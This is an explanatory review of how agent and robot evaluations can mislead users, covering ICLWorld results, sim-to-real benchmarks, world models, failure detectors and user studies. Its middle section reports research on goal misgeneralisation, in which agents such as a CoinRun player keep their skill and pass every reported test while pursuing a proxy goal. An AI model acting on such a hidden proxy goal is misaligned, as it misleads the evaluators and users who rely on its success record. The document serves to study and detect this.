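In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose language models that operate a computer or a simulated robot. The models read a rule or watch a video of someone applying it, and then act, instead of learning a policy for the task by reinforcement learning in its environment. The rule may specify, for example, an unusual text format or which items to select. The researchers ran 13 computer tasks twice, once exactly as in the video and once with new content to which the same rule applied.

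| Model | Same content as the video | New content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 92.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 100% | 69.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.6% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.2% | 15.4% |

The two frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 88% on the new content, while the average of the other four fell from 84.6% to 46.2%. When the models received the rule as text, average success did not change, so the new content was not harder in itself. The weaker models had mostly been copying the actions in the video. Qwen3.8-Max and the two frontier models all had perfect scores on the demonstrated content, so a user who saw only those runs could not have told the three apart. There were 13 tasks, so each counts for almost 8 percentage points and small differences between models mean little.

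The frontier models could apply a rule to new content, but they weren't reliable at operating robots. After watching a video, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 26.7% of 15 simulated robot tasks with new content, and GPT-6 Astra in 20.0%. The agents also answered multiple-choice questions about the rule before acting. On the robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of these questions correctly but completed only about 20% of the corresponding runs. A user who asked this agent what it was supposed to do would nearly always get the right answer, but would need its record on similar tasks to judge whether it could do it.

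## Agents that succeed in every reported environment for the wrong reason

Most of the agents in the previous tests failed because they lost their skill when something changed. An agent can also keep its skill and use it for the wrong purpose. Suppose the parcel drop-off was at the end of the longest corridor in all 20 of the supplier's layouts. A robot that had learned to drive to the end of the longest corridor would do as well in those layouts as one that had learned to find the drop-off. If the drop-off in the manager's building is halfway along the longest corridor, the first robot will still drive smoothly but will go past it.

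Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different reward from the one it was trained on. Their experiments, like the others in this section, test how agents behave, not how users interpret reports about them.

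### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a platform game from the Procgen collection. The agent starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The terrain varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent with the coin at a random accessible place. It still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

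Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated this in *CoinRun* with the same amount of training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. That figure overstates how much the agent was aiming for the coin, because an agent running from left to right often bumps into it. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Armstrong and colleagues scored the levels differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable.

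Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its own estimates of the return would have predicted its actions wrongly. The agent was trained with PPO, which uses one part of the network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the return. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic still gave its highest values just before the wall, but the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

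### Why more runs of the same kind don't help

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports that a CoinRun agent collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training. Suppose a supplier tests such an agent on 1,000 new levels and it succeeds in 950. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 93% to 96%, and the user can see that the agent had never encountered these levels. The supplier's report is accurate, and it is good evidence about new levels with the coin at the end. But it is misleading because the user wants to know whether the agent can collect coins, and the results don't show whether the coin affects what the agent does.

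Bayes' rule shows why a longer record would not help. Let $D$ be the results of all the runs so far, and compare the hypothesis that the agent heads for the coin with the hypothesis that it heads right:

$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid D)}{P(\text{right}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{coin})}{P(D\mid \text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{right})}.$$

If the coin is always at the right end, two equally skilful agents with these different goals would produce any given record with the same probability. The first fraction on the right-hand side is then 1, whether $D$ contains 20 runs or a million, so the user should be as unsure about the goal as before.

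A test of ten runs with the coin moved would be more useful. An agent that collects the coin 95% of the time wherever it lies would succeed in six or fewer runs only about once in a thousand such tests, but the agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained typically succeeds in six.

Adding a few of these levels to a large test and reporting only the overall success rate would hide the problem again. If the coin had been moved in 2% of the levels, and the agent succeeded in 59% of those and 95% of the rest, its overall success rate would be 94.3%.

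### Regularities that come from the agent's own habits

The designers of the CoinRun test put the coin at the end of every training level. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how an agent can produce a misleading regularity itself, which the paper calls policy confounding.

In one example, an agent starts at the left of a small maze and sees a green or purple signal, which it can remember but sees only at the start. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal of the same colour at the far end, −1 for reaching the wrong goal, and −0.1 for each step.

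1. Early in training, the agent wanders. It may be anywhere in the maze after either signal, so it needs to remember the colour.
2. It then discovers the shortest route to each goal. After a green signal it always goes up and along the upper path, and after a purple one it always goes down and along the lower path.
3. From then on, its location reveals what the signal was. On the upper path, the signal must have been green.
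4. The network no longer needs the signal to predict rewards or choose actions, so further training can teach it to ignore the signal and go by location alone.

Suau and colleagues use the "do" notation for interventions to distinguish habit from cause. Under its usual policy, the agent always earns 1 at the green goal because it only goes there after a green signal. If someone places the agent at the green goal, written $\text{do}(L = \text{green goal})$, the reward may be 1 or −1, depending on a signal that the agent no longer takes into account.

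To test this, they trained agents with PPO and put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. The return in the icy maze rose at first, then fell once the agents had settled on their two routes, while the return in the ordinary maze stayed high. The ice only pushed the agents onto paths they could have taken in the ordinary maze. Anyone who watched the agents in the ordinary maze would have seen them repeatedly reach the correct goal with either signal, and could reasonably have concluded that they were following the signal.

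Broader experience during training helped. DQN, a method that also learns from stored experience, did well on the ice when it kept the last 100,000 steps, but its performance declined when it kept only the last 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones during training also worked in this maze. Random actions weren't always enough in another task, where the agent has to fetch a key before going to a door. The agent had learned to treat being near the door as a sign that it already had the key.

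These grid worlds are tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often policy confounding occurs in realistic settings. They describe earlier experiments, however, in which agents relied on a timer, their own posture or their previous actions to tell how far they had progressed. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five studies with evidence of policy confounding, including the one by Weltevrede and colleagues.

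The detours that Frost and colleagues use could expose this kind of failure. An exploration policy could carry the agent from the upper path to the lower one after a green signal, and the video would show what it did next. Detours would not expose the CoinRun failure, because moving the coin requires editing the level, which no sequence of actions can do.

### Separating the features

Langosco and colleagues produced similar failures in other games. The table lists them with CoinRun and the icy maze. The reports to the user are illustrative, except for the 95% figure.

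| Task | What was always true in training | What a user could truthfully be told | What happened when it stopped being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right-hand end | "Collects the coin in about 95% of levels" | The agent usually ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is in the top right corner | "Finds the cheese in new mazes" | The agent went to the top right corner |
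| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | "Opens chests in new mazes" | With more keys than chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
| Maze with a signal | The agent's path matches the signal | "Reaches the goal of the right colour" | After slipping on the ice, the agent could no longer choose the right goal |

The remedy is to test the suspected feature in pairs, as with the wooden and glass doors. The supplier could make ten deliveries with the drop-off at the end of the longest corridor and ten in the same building with the drop-off elsewhere, and report the two success rates separately.

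Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) report results in much this way in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They tested an agent in 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese, then coloured each square of a map by the agent's average return when the cheese was there. The map shows whether the agent finds the cheese everywhere or only near the corner.

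A success rate for the changed condition also needs a baseline. The crude program scored 55.50% without responding to the coin at all, nearly as well as the agent's 59% with moved coins. Without that comparison, 59% would suggest a coin-seeking agent that finds these levels hard. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with a policy that treated the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that policy, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

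### Knowing which feature to suspect

All these experimenters knew which features to separate because they had designed the environments, an advantage the facilities manager's supplier doesn't have. The drop-off points may also have been near lifts, under bright lights or beside a particular sign, and there are too many combinations of these features to test. Testing one feature at a time takes far fewer runs, but it can only rule out features that someone has listed.

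General knowledge about neural networks is only a limited guide to which goal an agent has learned. In another of the mazes that Langosco and colleagues built, an agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, most of them with a second stage of training on a different object, and then had each agent choose between two objects in 276 pairings. An agent's choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to some of them correctly predicted which object it would prefer in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing.

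Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicted their agents' preferences from training history with good accuracy. If the model also works outside small mazes, a supplier could use the training history to decide which features to separate first. These results also give users a reason to ask about every stage of training, not only the most recent.

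Developers can also look for possible wrong reasons by reading the agent's policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study with SYMPOL, a method that trains the policy as a decision tree. The goal was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent solved the task consistently. Its developers could look for misdirected behaviour in the tree itself, whereas a neural network would have required extra tools or specially designed tests.

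An agent that has learned the wrong goal may not signal that a situation is unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert agent for help when it was uncertain. When they measured uncertainty by the probabilities the agent gave its actions, it rarely asked for help when it encountered the misplaced coin. It mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall.

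Trinh and colleagues also trained two helper programs on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The helper given the screen image called 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given the agent's internal features called less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to call near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's network probably doesn't represent the coin. If so, measuring similarity by the agent's internal features would class levels with moved coins as familiar.

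Plaut describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the agent was more likely to have asked the longer a level went on. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm.

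### Preventing it in training

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. The coin may not have to appear everywhere during training, since an agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and the misleading one called for different behaviour. Ordinary training on randomly generated levels failed until this share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. It failed because rare levels contribute little to the average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the goals differ in 1% of levels, an agent that fails all of those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, and training may stop before correcting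 such a small loss.

They therefore tried methods that choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best achievable return in a level $\theta$ and the return of the current policy $\pi$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is elsewhere, so the algorithm keeps returning to levels with the cheese elsewhere. In this game, all the regret-based methods tested worked when the goals differed in only 1% of the randomly generated levels. The most flexible method, given the exact best return for each level, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When it had to estimate the best return from past runs, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

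No one has to name the misleading goal in advance, but the method needs some levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one. If the generator always puts the cheese in the corner, the algorithm can't select a level with the cheese elsewhere. A version that could edit levels overcame this only when its edits could move the cheese out of the corner, and a person had to decide what the edits could change.

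## Trials on physical robots

The supplier could avoid many trial deliveries by running the robot in a computer model of the manager's building, or by giving its network photographs edited to include glass doors. Either substitute is useful only if its results predict how the real robot will perform. Researchers check this by testing the same policies with the substitute and on physical robots, and comparing the results.

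Nearly all the policies in these trials learned by imitating demonstrations. Only one of the hardware comparisons below, on a walking humanoid, used policies trained by reinforcement learning. The trials also tested the predictions without giving them to end users, so the results don't show whether a facilities manager would interpret a predicted success rate correctly.

### Three ways to be right

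A prediction can be right about the order of the policies, the order of the conditions, or the success rate itself. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) gives an example in which the order of the policies is right but the success rates are wrong. The SO-101 is a 3D-printed robot arm that costs about $120–150 in parts. Hickok built a simulated copy of one and tested five policies on tasks such as placing one household object between two others. Four had learned from demonstrations recorded in the simulator. The fifth was a language model that planned the movements and called one of the other policies, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp objects. Each policy attempted the same 45 layouts in simulation and on the real arm, for a total of 225 real runs.

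| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The usual measure of agreement between two orders is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

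where $n$ is the number of policies and $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, as here, and −1 for opposite ones. Many robotics studies also report the mean maximum rank violation, which gives more weight to confusing two policies that are far apart:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf 1[\text{the prediction puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}].$$

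$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. If the simulator had ranked the top two policies in the wrong order, the MMRV would have been $(0.11 + 0.11)/5 = 0.044$, because their success rates on the real arm are 11 percentage points apart. Both measures also work when a researcher takes one policy and ranks changes in conditions, such as lighting or table height, by how much they lower its success rate.

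The mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predicted and real success rates, measures the third kind of accuracy. It is 21 points here, despite the perfect ranking. The predicted differences between policies are also unreliable, since Galaxea 0.5 led GR00T by 11 points in simulation and by 29 on the real arm. Many studies report the Pearson correlation, which is 0.90 here. It measures how closely the pairs of success rates follow a straight line, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still score a perfect 1.

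Part of the error arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. GR00T put a single object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated runs and 3 of 9 real ones.

### Choosing between policies

A manager choosing between several robots may only need to know how they rank. Simulators often rank them correctly, but a simulator that works for one set of policies may fail on the next. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot set-ups, and its rankings largely matched the real ones for the policies of the time. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested three simulators with five newer policies and 1,115 real runs. The average Spearman correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40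 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), SIMPLER's agreement with published real results for five policies corresponds to ranking eight of the ten pairs correctly.

Five policies is a small sample for this test, because a random ordering would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time and a perfect correlation once in 120 times.

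Newer simulators copy the appearance of a particular room. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, turn a video of two to five minutes into a simulated scene, and report an average Pearson correlation of 0.9 with real performance. A supplier could film the manager's building in the same way. But even a good ranking can come with success rates that are far off:

- In *SimFoundry* (2026), the policy π0 succeeded in 100% of real attempts to stack dishes and 34% of simulated ones. The simulator still ranked the three policies tested on this task correctly.
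- In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, with a mean error of 31 points. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, and the simulated ones were 37.5% and 73.75%.

Hickok recommends reading simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones. That fits the SO-101 results but would be badly wrong for the dish-stacking policy. So a manager can't apply a standard discount to a simulator's success rates without knowing how that simulator has erred before.

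The trial with reinforcement learning was much less encouraging. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk in simulation and saved many versions of its policy. They had 13 versions step in place in a second simulator and on the real robot. The Spearman correlation between the versions' rankings in the second simulator and on the robot was below 0.25, and the reward during training was negatively correlated with the ranking on the robot.

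They then tested five policies on foam pads, baseballs and frisbees, and imitated this terrain in the simulator by pushing on the robot's feet and ankles. The correlation between simulated and real performance was 1.0 when the score covered several aspects of walking, but −0.3 when it covered only the stability of the torso. A simulator can therefore predict one measure of performance well and another badly, even with the same policies and terrain.

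All these versions came from two training runs, so they probably differed less than Hickok's policies, which would make them harder to rank. But developers face the same difficulty when they choose which saved version to deploy. Khor and Weng did better with a pessimistic estimate, the worst average score possible if the robot's real states differed from the simulated ones by a limited amount. This raised the correlation for the 13 versions to as much as 0.55. The improvement depended on how large a difference they allowed, and they could find the best value only by comparing the predictions with the real results.

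### Finding the conditions that cause failures

A manager with one robot needs to know which features of the building will cause trouble. The anomaly detector in *Predictive Red Teaming* can help to find out. It examines photographs from the start of a run, edited to show a condition $f$, and the predicted success rate is the share that it doesn't flag as unfamiliar to the policy:

$$\hat R_f = 1 - \alpha_f,$$

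where $\alpha_f$ is the share flagged. The researchers tested two policies that had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations. Both succeeded in about 65% of normal runs, so the researchers set the threshold to flag about 35% of normal images.

The share of unfamiliar images is not mathematically guaranteed to equal the share of failures, so the researchers checked the predictions in over 500 real trials. The trials covered twelve conditions, including coloured lights, coloured tables, a laptop among the objects and a person standing nearby. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and real order of the conditions was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. For the first policy, the method correctly predicted that a different table height would greatly reduce performance and that a person near the table would have very little effect. Changing the table height by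 a few centimetres cut the real success rate to about 10%, while the person's presence hardly changed it.

The mean error in the success rates was 10 points for the first policy and 19 for the second. The researchers made only about 20 real runs per condition, and with so few runs, chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 9 points. The first policy's error is therefore almost as small as this test could detect, while the second's is about twice what chance would explain.

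The developers used these predictions to decide where to collect more data. They recorded about an hour of new demonstrations under each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to do worst. Further training on these demonstrations made the success rate under those conditions two to seven times as high.

The method can't detect a change that leaves the image the same, such as a heavier object or, in Hickok's trial, a lighter bin. The edited images are also flawed, since recolouring the light doesn't change the shadows as a real lamp would. Better editing would not remove all the error, because the mean errors were still 20 and 21 points when the researchers gave the detector real photographs of the changed conditions. However, these estimates used only about 20 photographs per condition.

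Simulators can also rank conditions in the wrong order. *A Practical Recipe* compared how much four kinds of change hurt each of five policies. For each policy, the least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. The table shows each change's average score across the policies.

| Where tested | Appearance | Wording of the instruction | Layout | Unseen object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
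| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not tested |

The kinds of change rank in the same order of harm in REALM as on the real robot. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on layouts first, although unseen objects did more harm on the real robot. The real-robot figures come from only five runs for each policy, task and kind of change, but they are averaged over nine tasks.

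### Generated video

A world model is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after each action. The robot's policy acts on the generated images as if they were real, so nobody has to build a simulator of the scene. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 into a world model. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, all trained on human demonstrations.

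The first test used 80 combinations of scene and instruction similar to the training data. People watched the generated videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted success rates ranked the eight versions accurately but were too low.

The researchers then edited the first image of a scene to change the background, add a small or large soft toy, or add an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They recreated these scenes with real props. For the version that had done best in ordinary scenes, the model correctly predicted that the toys would lower its success rate least and the unfamiliar object most. The MMRV for the conditions was 0.06, which is what swapping two of the four conditions in the ranking would give if their real success rates were 12 percentage points apart. The predicted success rates were again too low. All five versions tested did so badly with unfamiliar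 objects that the model had difficulty ranking them on that change.

The videos also suggested why the robot failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana. The manager couldn't learn this from a success rate, or from a method that examines only the first image. Generated scenes let the researchers look for dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In one video, the gripper touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block, and the robot did the same in a real test with props. However, each video lasted only eight seconds, and the model had trouble with contact between the gripper and small objects. In one case, an object appeared out of nowhere.

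Other teams report high correlations, but some of their tests were easier than the manager's problem. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.88, with 20 real runs per policy. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), the correlation was strong for policies trained by imitation, but the researchers took every starting position from the range they had trained the model on. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. Its world model received the policy's sequence of actions along with the first image. If those actions came from the real runs, as the matched sessions suggest, a supplier could use the method only after the robot had run in the building.

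World models find it harder to predict how small changes in a scene affect a policy's success rate. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed sharply. The actual success rates came from a conventional simulator, not a physical robot. The models underestimated the difference in 95.2% of the comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

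One possible reason is that these models learn mostly from successful runs. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a recorded attempt in which a robot failed to lift a milk carton. The instruction given to the model specified this failure, but the generated video showed a clean lift. A world model with this bias could make a robot look reliable in the conditions where the manager most needs a warning.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real runs

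A supplier can measure a simulator's error in some environments and subtract it from the results in the rest. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* does this with a technique called prediction-powered inference. Testers run the policy both in reality and in simulation in $n$ environments, and only in simulation in $N$ others. In the simplest version, the estimated average performance is

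$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i),$$

where $Y_i$ is the real result in environment $i$ and $f_i$ is the simulated one. Suppose the delivery robot succeeds in 18 of 20 real layouts, in 16 of the same 20 in simulation, and in 85% of 1,000 other simulated layouts. The simulator was 10 points too low where the supplier could check it, so the estimate is $85\% + 10\% = 95\%$.

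The method also gives a confidence interval for the real average. The interval is valid however inaccurate the simulator is, provided that all the environments are a random sample from the same distribution. If the simulator is always 10 points too low, the second term removes the error. But if its errors vary a lot from one layout to the next, 20 layouts are too few to measure the average error well. More simulated runs can't solve this, because they make only the first term more precise.

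The researchers tested two policies trained by imitation on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items, each in several positions. For the first policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method needed over 25% less hardware testing to reach an equally narrow interval. For the second, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When the researchers left out the second policy's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer reduced the hardware testing needed. The additional simulated objects came from a separate library, so the assumption that all the objects came from a single distribution held only approximately.

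A supplier may also check the results after every real run and stop when they look good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval invalid. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulated and real runs in a way that allows stopping at any time, but demonstrates this only on synthetic examples.

### Warnings during a run

Even an accurate prediction can stop being relevant when something in the building changes. A warning system compares the robot's current run with the runs its developers have tested. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes the usual design. At each moment, the detector scores how far the latest observations and actions depart from normal, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that developers set from successful runs.

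Conformal prediction gives a rule for setting the threshold. Suppose the supplier records the highest score in each of 99 successful deliveries and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold. The chance of a false alarm in another successful delivery under the same conditions is then at most 5%. The rule uses the highest score from each whole delivery because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of moments checked. If that chance were 1% at each of 100 independent moments, 63% of successful deliveries would set off an alarm.

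This rule limits false alarms but not misses, the failures that happen without a warning, because successful runs don't show what failures look like. Suppose 100 of 1,000 deliveries fail, and two detectors each raise a false alarm in 5% of the 900 successful ones, which is 45 deliveries. One detector might catch 80 of the 100 failures, so most of its alarms are correct. The other might catch only 30, so most of its alarms are false and 70 failures come without warning.

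The limit on false alarms also no longer applies once conditions change. In a new building, the detector might raise an alarm on nearly every delivery because the walls are a different colour, even if the robot copes well. The threshold in *Predictive Red Teaming* would be unsuitable for an alarm even in familiar surroundings, because it is set to flag about 35% of normal images. To report a miss rate, the supplier needs a set of failed runs, such as collisions with glass doors, and must count how often the alarm came early enough to stop the robot.

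## User studies in which people watch the agent

An accurate record of the robot's performance is of little use if it misleads the facilities manager about what the robot will do. Unlike the experiments on agents and robots, user studies test explanations on people. Researchers show participants videos of an agent and then ask questions that have a correct answer, such as whether the agent will reach its goal from a new starting point. Most participants were members of the public whom the researchers recruited and paid online.

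### Ten videos of a four-room grid

The study by Frost and colleagues comes closest to the manager's problem, because it asked people about an agent in a situation it had not trained for. Each participant watched ten videos of an agent moving through a grid of four connected rooms, then answered ten questions. The researchers chose the videos in one of three ways:

- Random videos showed ordinary runs, all starting in the same room.
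- Critical-state videos also started in that room, but contained the ten states in which the policy was most certain about its next action.
- Exploratory videos began after a hand-written program had taken the agent to a random reachable cell.

Some participants saw the start of a run and had to pick the agent's true continuation from three videos. The agent had trained from one room and usually reached its goal from there, but in the questions it started in another room, where it usually failed. One false video came from a policy that always succeeded, and the other from a policy that failed in a visibly different way.

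Other participants had to predict whether an agent would succeed from a given position. The researchers used two agents, one that succeeded only from the room where the ordinary videos started and one that succeeded only from a different room. The questions covered all four rooms.

| Videos shown | Recognising behaviour | People | Predicting success | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
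| Critical states | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Exploratory states | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

The exploratory group did significantly better than the other two at recognising behaviour. The differences in predicting success were not significant, but a study with groups of this size could easily miss a real difference of six points. Even if all participants were equally good at the task, the gap between two groups would have to be about ten points to be significant.

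### Why familiar videos misled people

Someone guessing would have picked the right continuation a third of the time. Ten people guessing on ten questions each would together score below 20% less than once in 500 attempts, so the people who saw random videos or critical states weren't guessing. To score 4%, they had to reject the right video almost every time, which requires a definite but mistaken belief.

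The participants probably believed the agent would succeed. They had mostly watched it reach its goal, and one of the three answers showed an agent reaching the goal from the other room. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere.

The score of 4% partly reflects which wrong answers were offered. If both false videos had shown failures, people who expected success would have had no obvious wrong answer to pick, and might have scored closer to 33%. No group answered without watching any videos, so some of the optimism may have been there from the start. But all three groups chose from the same kinds of answers, and the exploratory group did much better, so the videos people watched did matter.

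The exploratory group's 36% is still poor. A viewer who had learned only that the agent fails in the other room could have ruled out the successful video and guessed between the remaining two, scoring about 50%. The scores for predicting success are also less impressive than they look. Each agent succeeded from only one room in four, so if the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%, more than any group did.

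The hand-written explorer reached every part of the grid, so the exploratory videos included several runs from the room used in the recognition questions, while the other videos included none. The study therefore compares people who had seen the agent in the target situation with people who had not. It doesn't show how well people judge a target situation that only resembles those they have seen, as the manager must do with videos from other buildings.

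People take similarity into account when they decide how much to trust a robot on a new task. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) had 32 people watch a robot either succeed at two tasks or fail at both. One experiment used a real household robot that fetched objects and moved around a room, and another used a self-driving car in virtual reality. Participants rated their trust in the robot on a seven-point scale, for the tasks they had watched and for others. In the household experiment, ratings for an unseen task differed from ratings for the observed task by an average of 0.28 points when the two were in the same category and 1.78 points when they were not.

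The researchers had programmed the robot's successes and failures in advance, so the ratings show how people extend trust but not whether that trust is justified. The rooms in the four-room grid looked much alike, so people who judged by appearance had little reason to expect a failure. The manager could make the same mistake with two office buildings that differ mainly in their doors.

In *Explaining robot policies*, Watkins, Huang and colleagues (2021) draw firmer conclusions about which videos to show. They report that critical states help people understand a policy more quickly when there are many possible states, and that exploratory states are more effective when the test environment differs from the training environment. The ten people who wrote this paper are the same people who wrote the earlier papers by Huang and colleagues and Frost and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.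 In the four-room grid, exploratory states had a clear advantage for recognising behaviour but not for predicting success.

### Good moments, bad moments and ordinary ones

A supplier who shows the robot in its usual surroundings still has to decide which moments to include. Sequeira and Gervasio, in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared eleven ways of choosing them. They used Frogger, a video game in which the player moves frogs across a road and then over floating logs to lily pads, and trained three agents with different weaknesses:

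- The optimised agent had well-tuned vision and reached level 4.6 on average.
- The high-vision agent could see cars from far away, which made it so cautious on the road that it often ran out of moves. It reached level 2.0.
- The fear-water agent received a penalty for dying in the river that was twice as large as the reward for reaching a lily pad. It never reached a lily pad, so it never left level 1.

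The analysis covered 77 people, each of whom saw six of the eleven kinds of summary. Most summaries consisted of four clips of about five seconds, without the score or level. Participants watched all three agents side by side and rated how much they agreed that each could reach advanced levels and that each needed help. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their comparison of the agents and the agents' actual relative performance, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible mismatch.

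| Moments shown | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Adverse only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Frequent only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Favourable and adverse | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Frequent and rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One run from an adverse moment to a favourable one | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Here, a moment is "favourable" if the agent estimates a higher return from it than from any state that could come next, and "adverse" if it estimates a lower one. People who watched only adverse moments tended to think that all three agents failed equally. Those who watched only favourable moments had a fair idea of which agent needed help, but a poor one of how the high-vision agent played. On the question of which parts of the game that agent needed to practise, the divergence was 0.47 with favourable moments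 and 0.04 with a mixture of frequent and rare ones.

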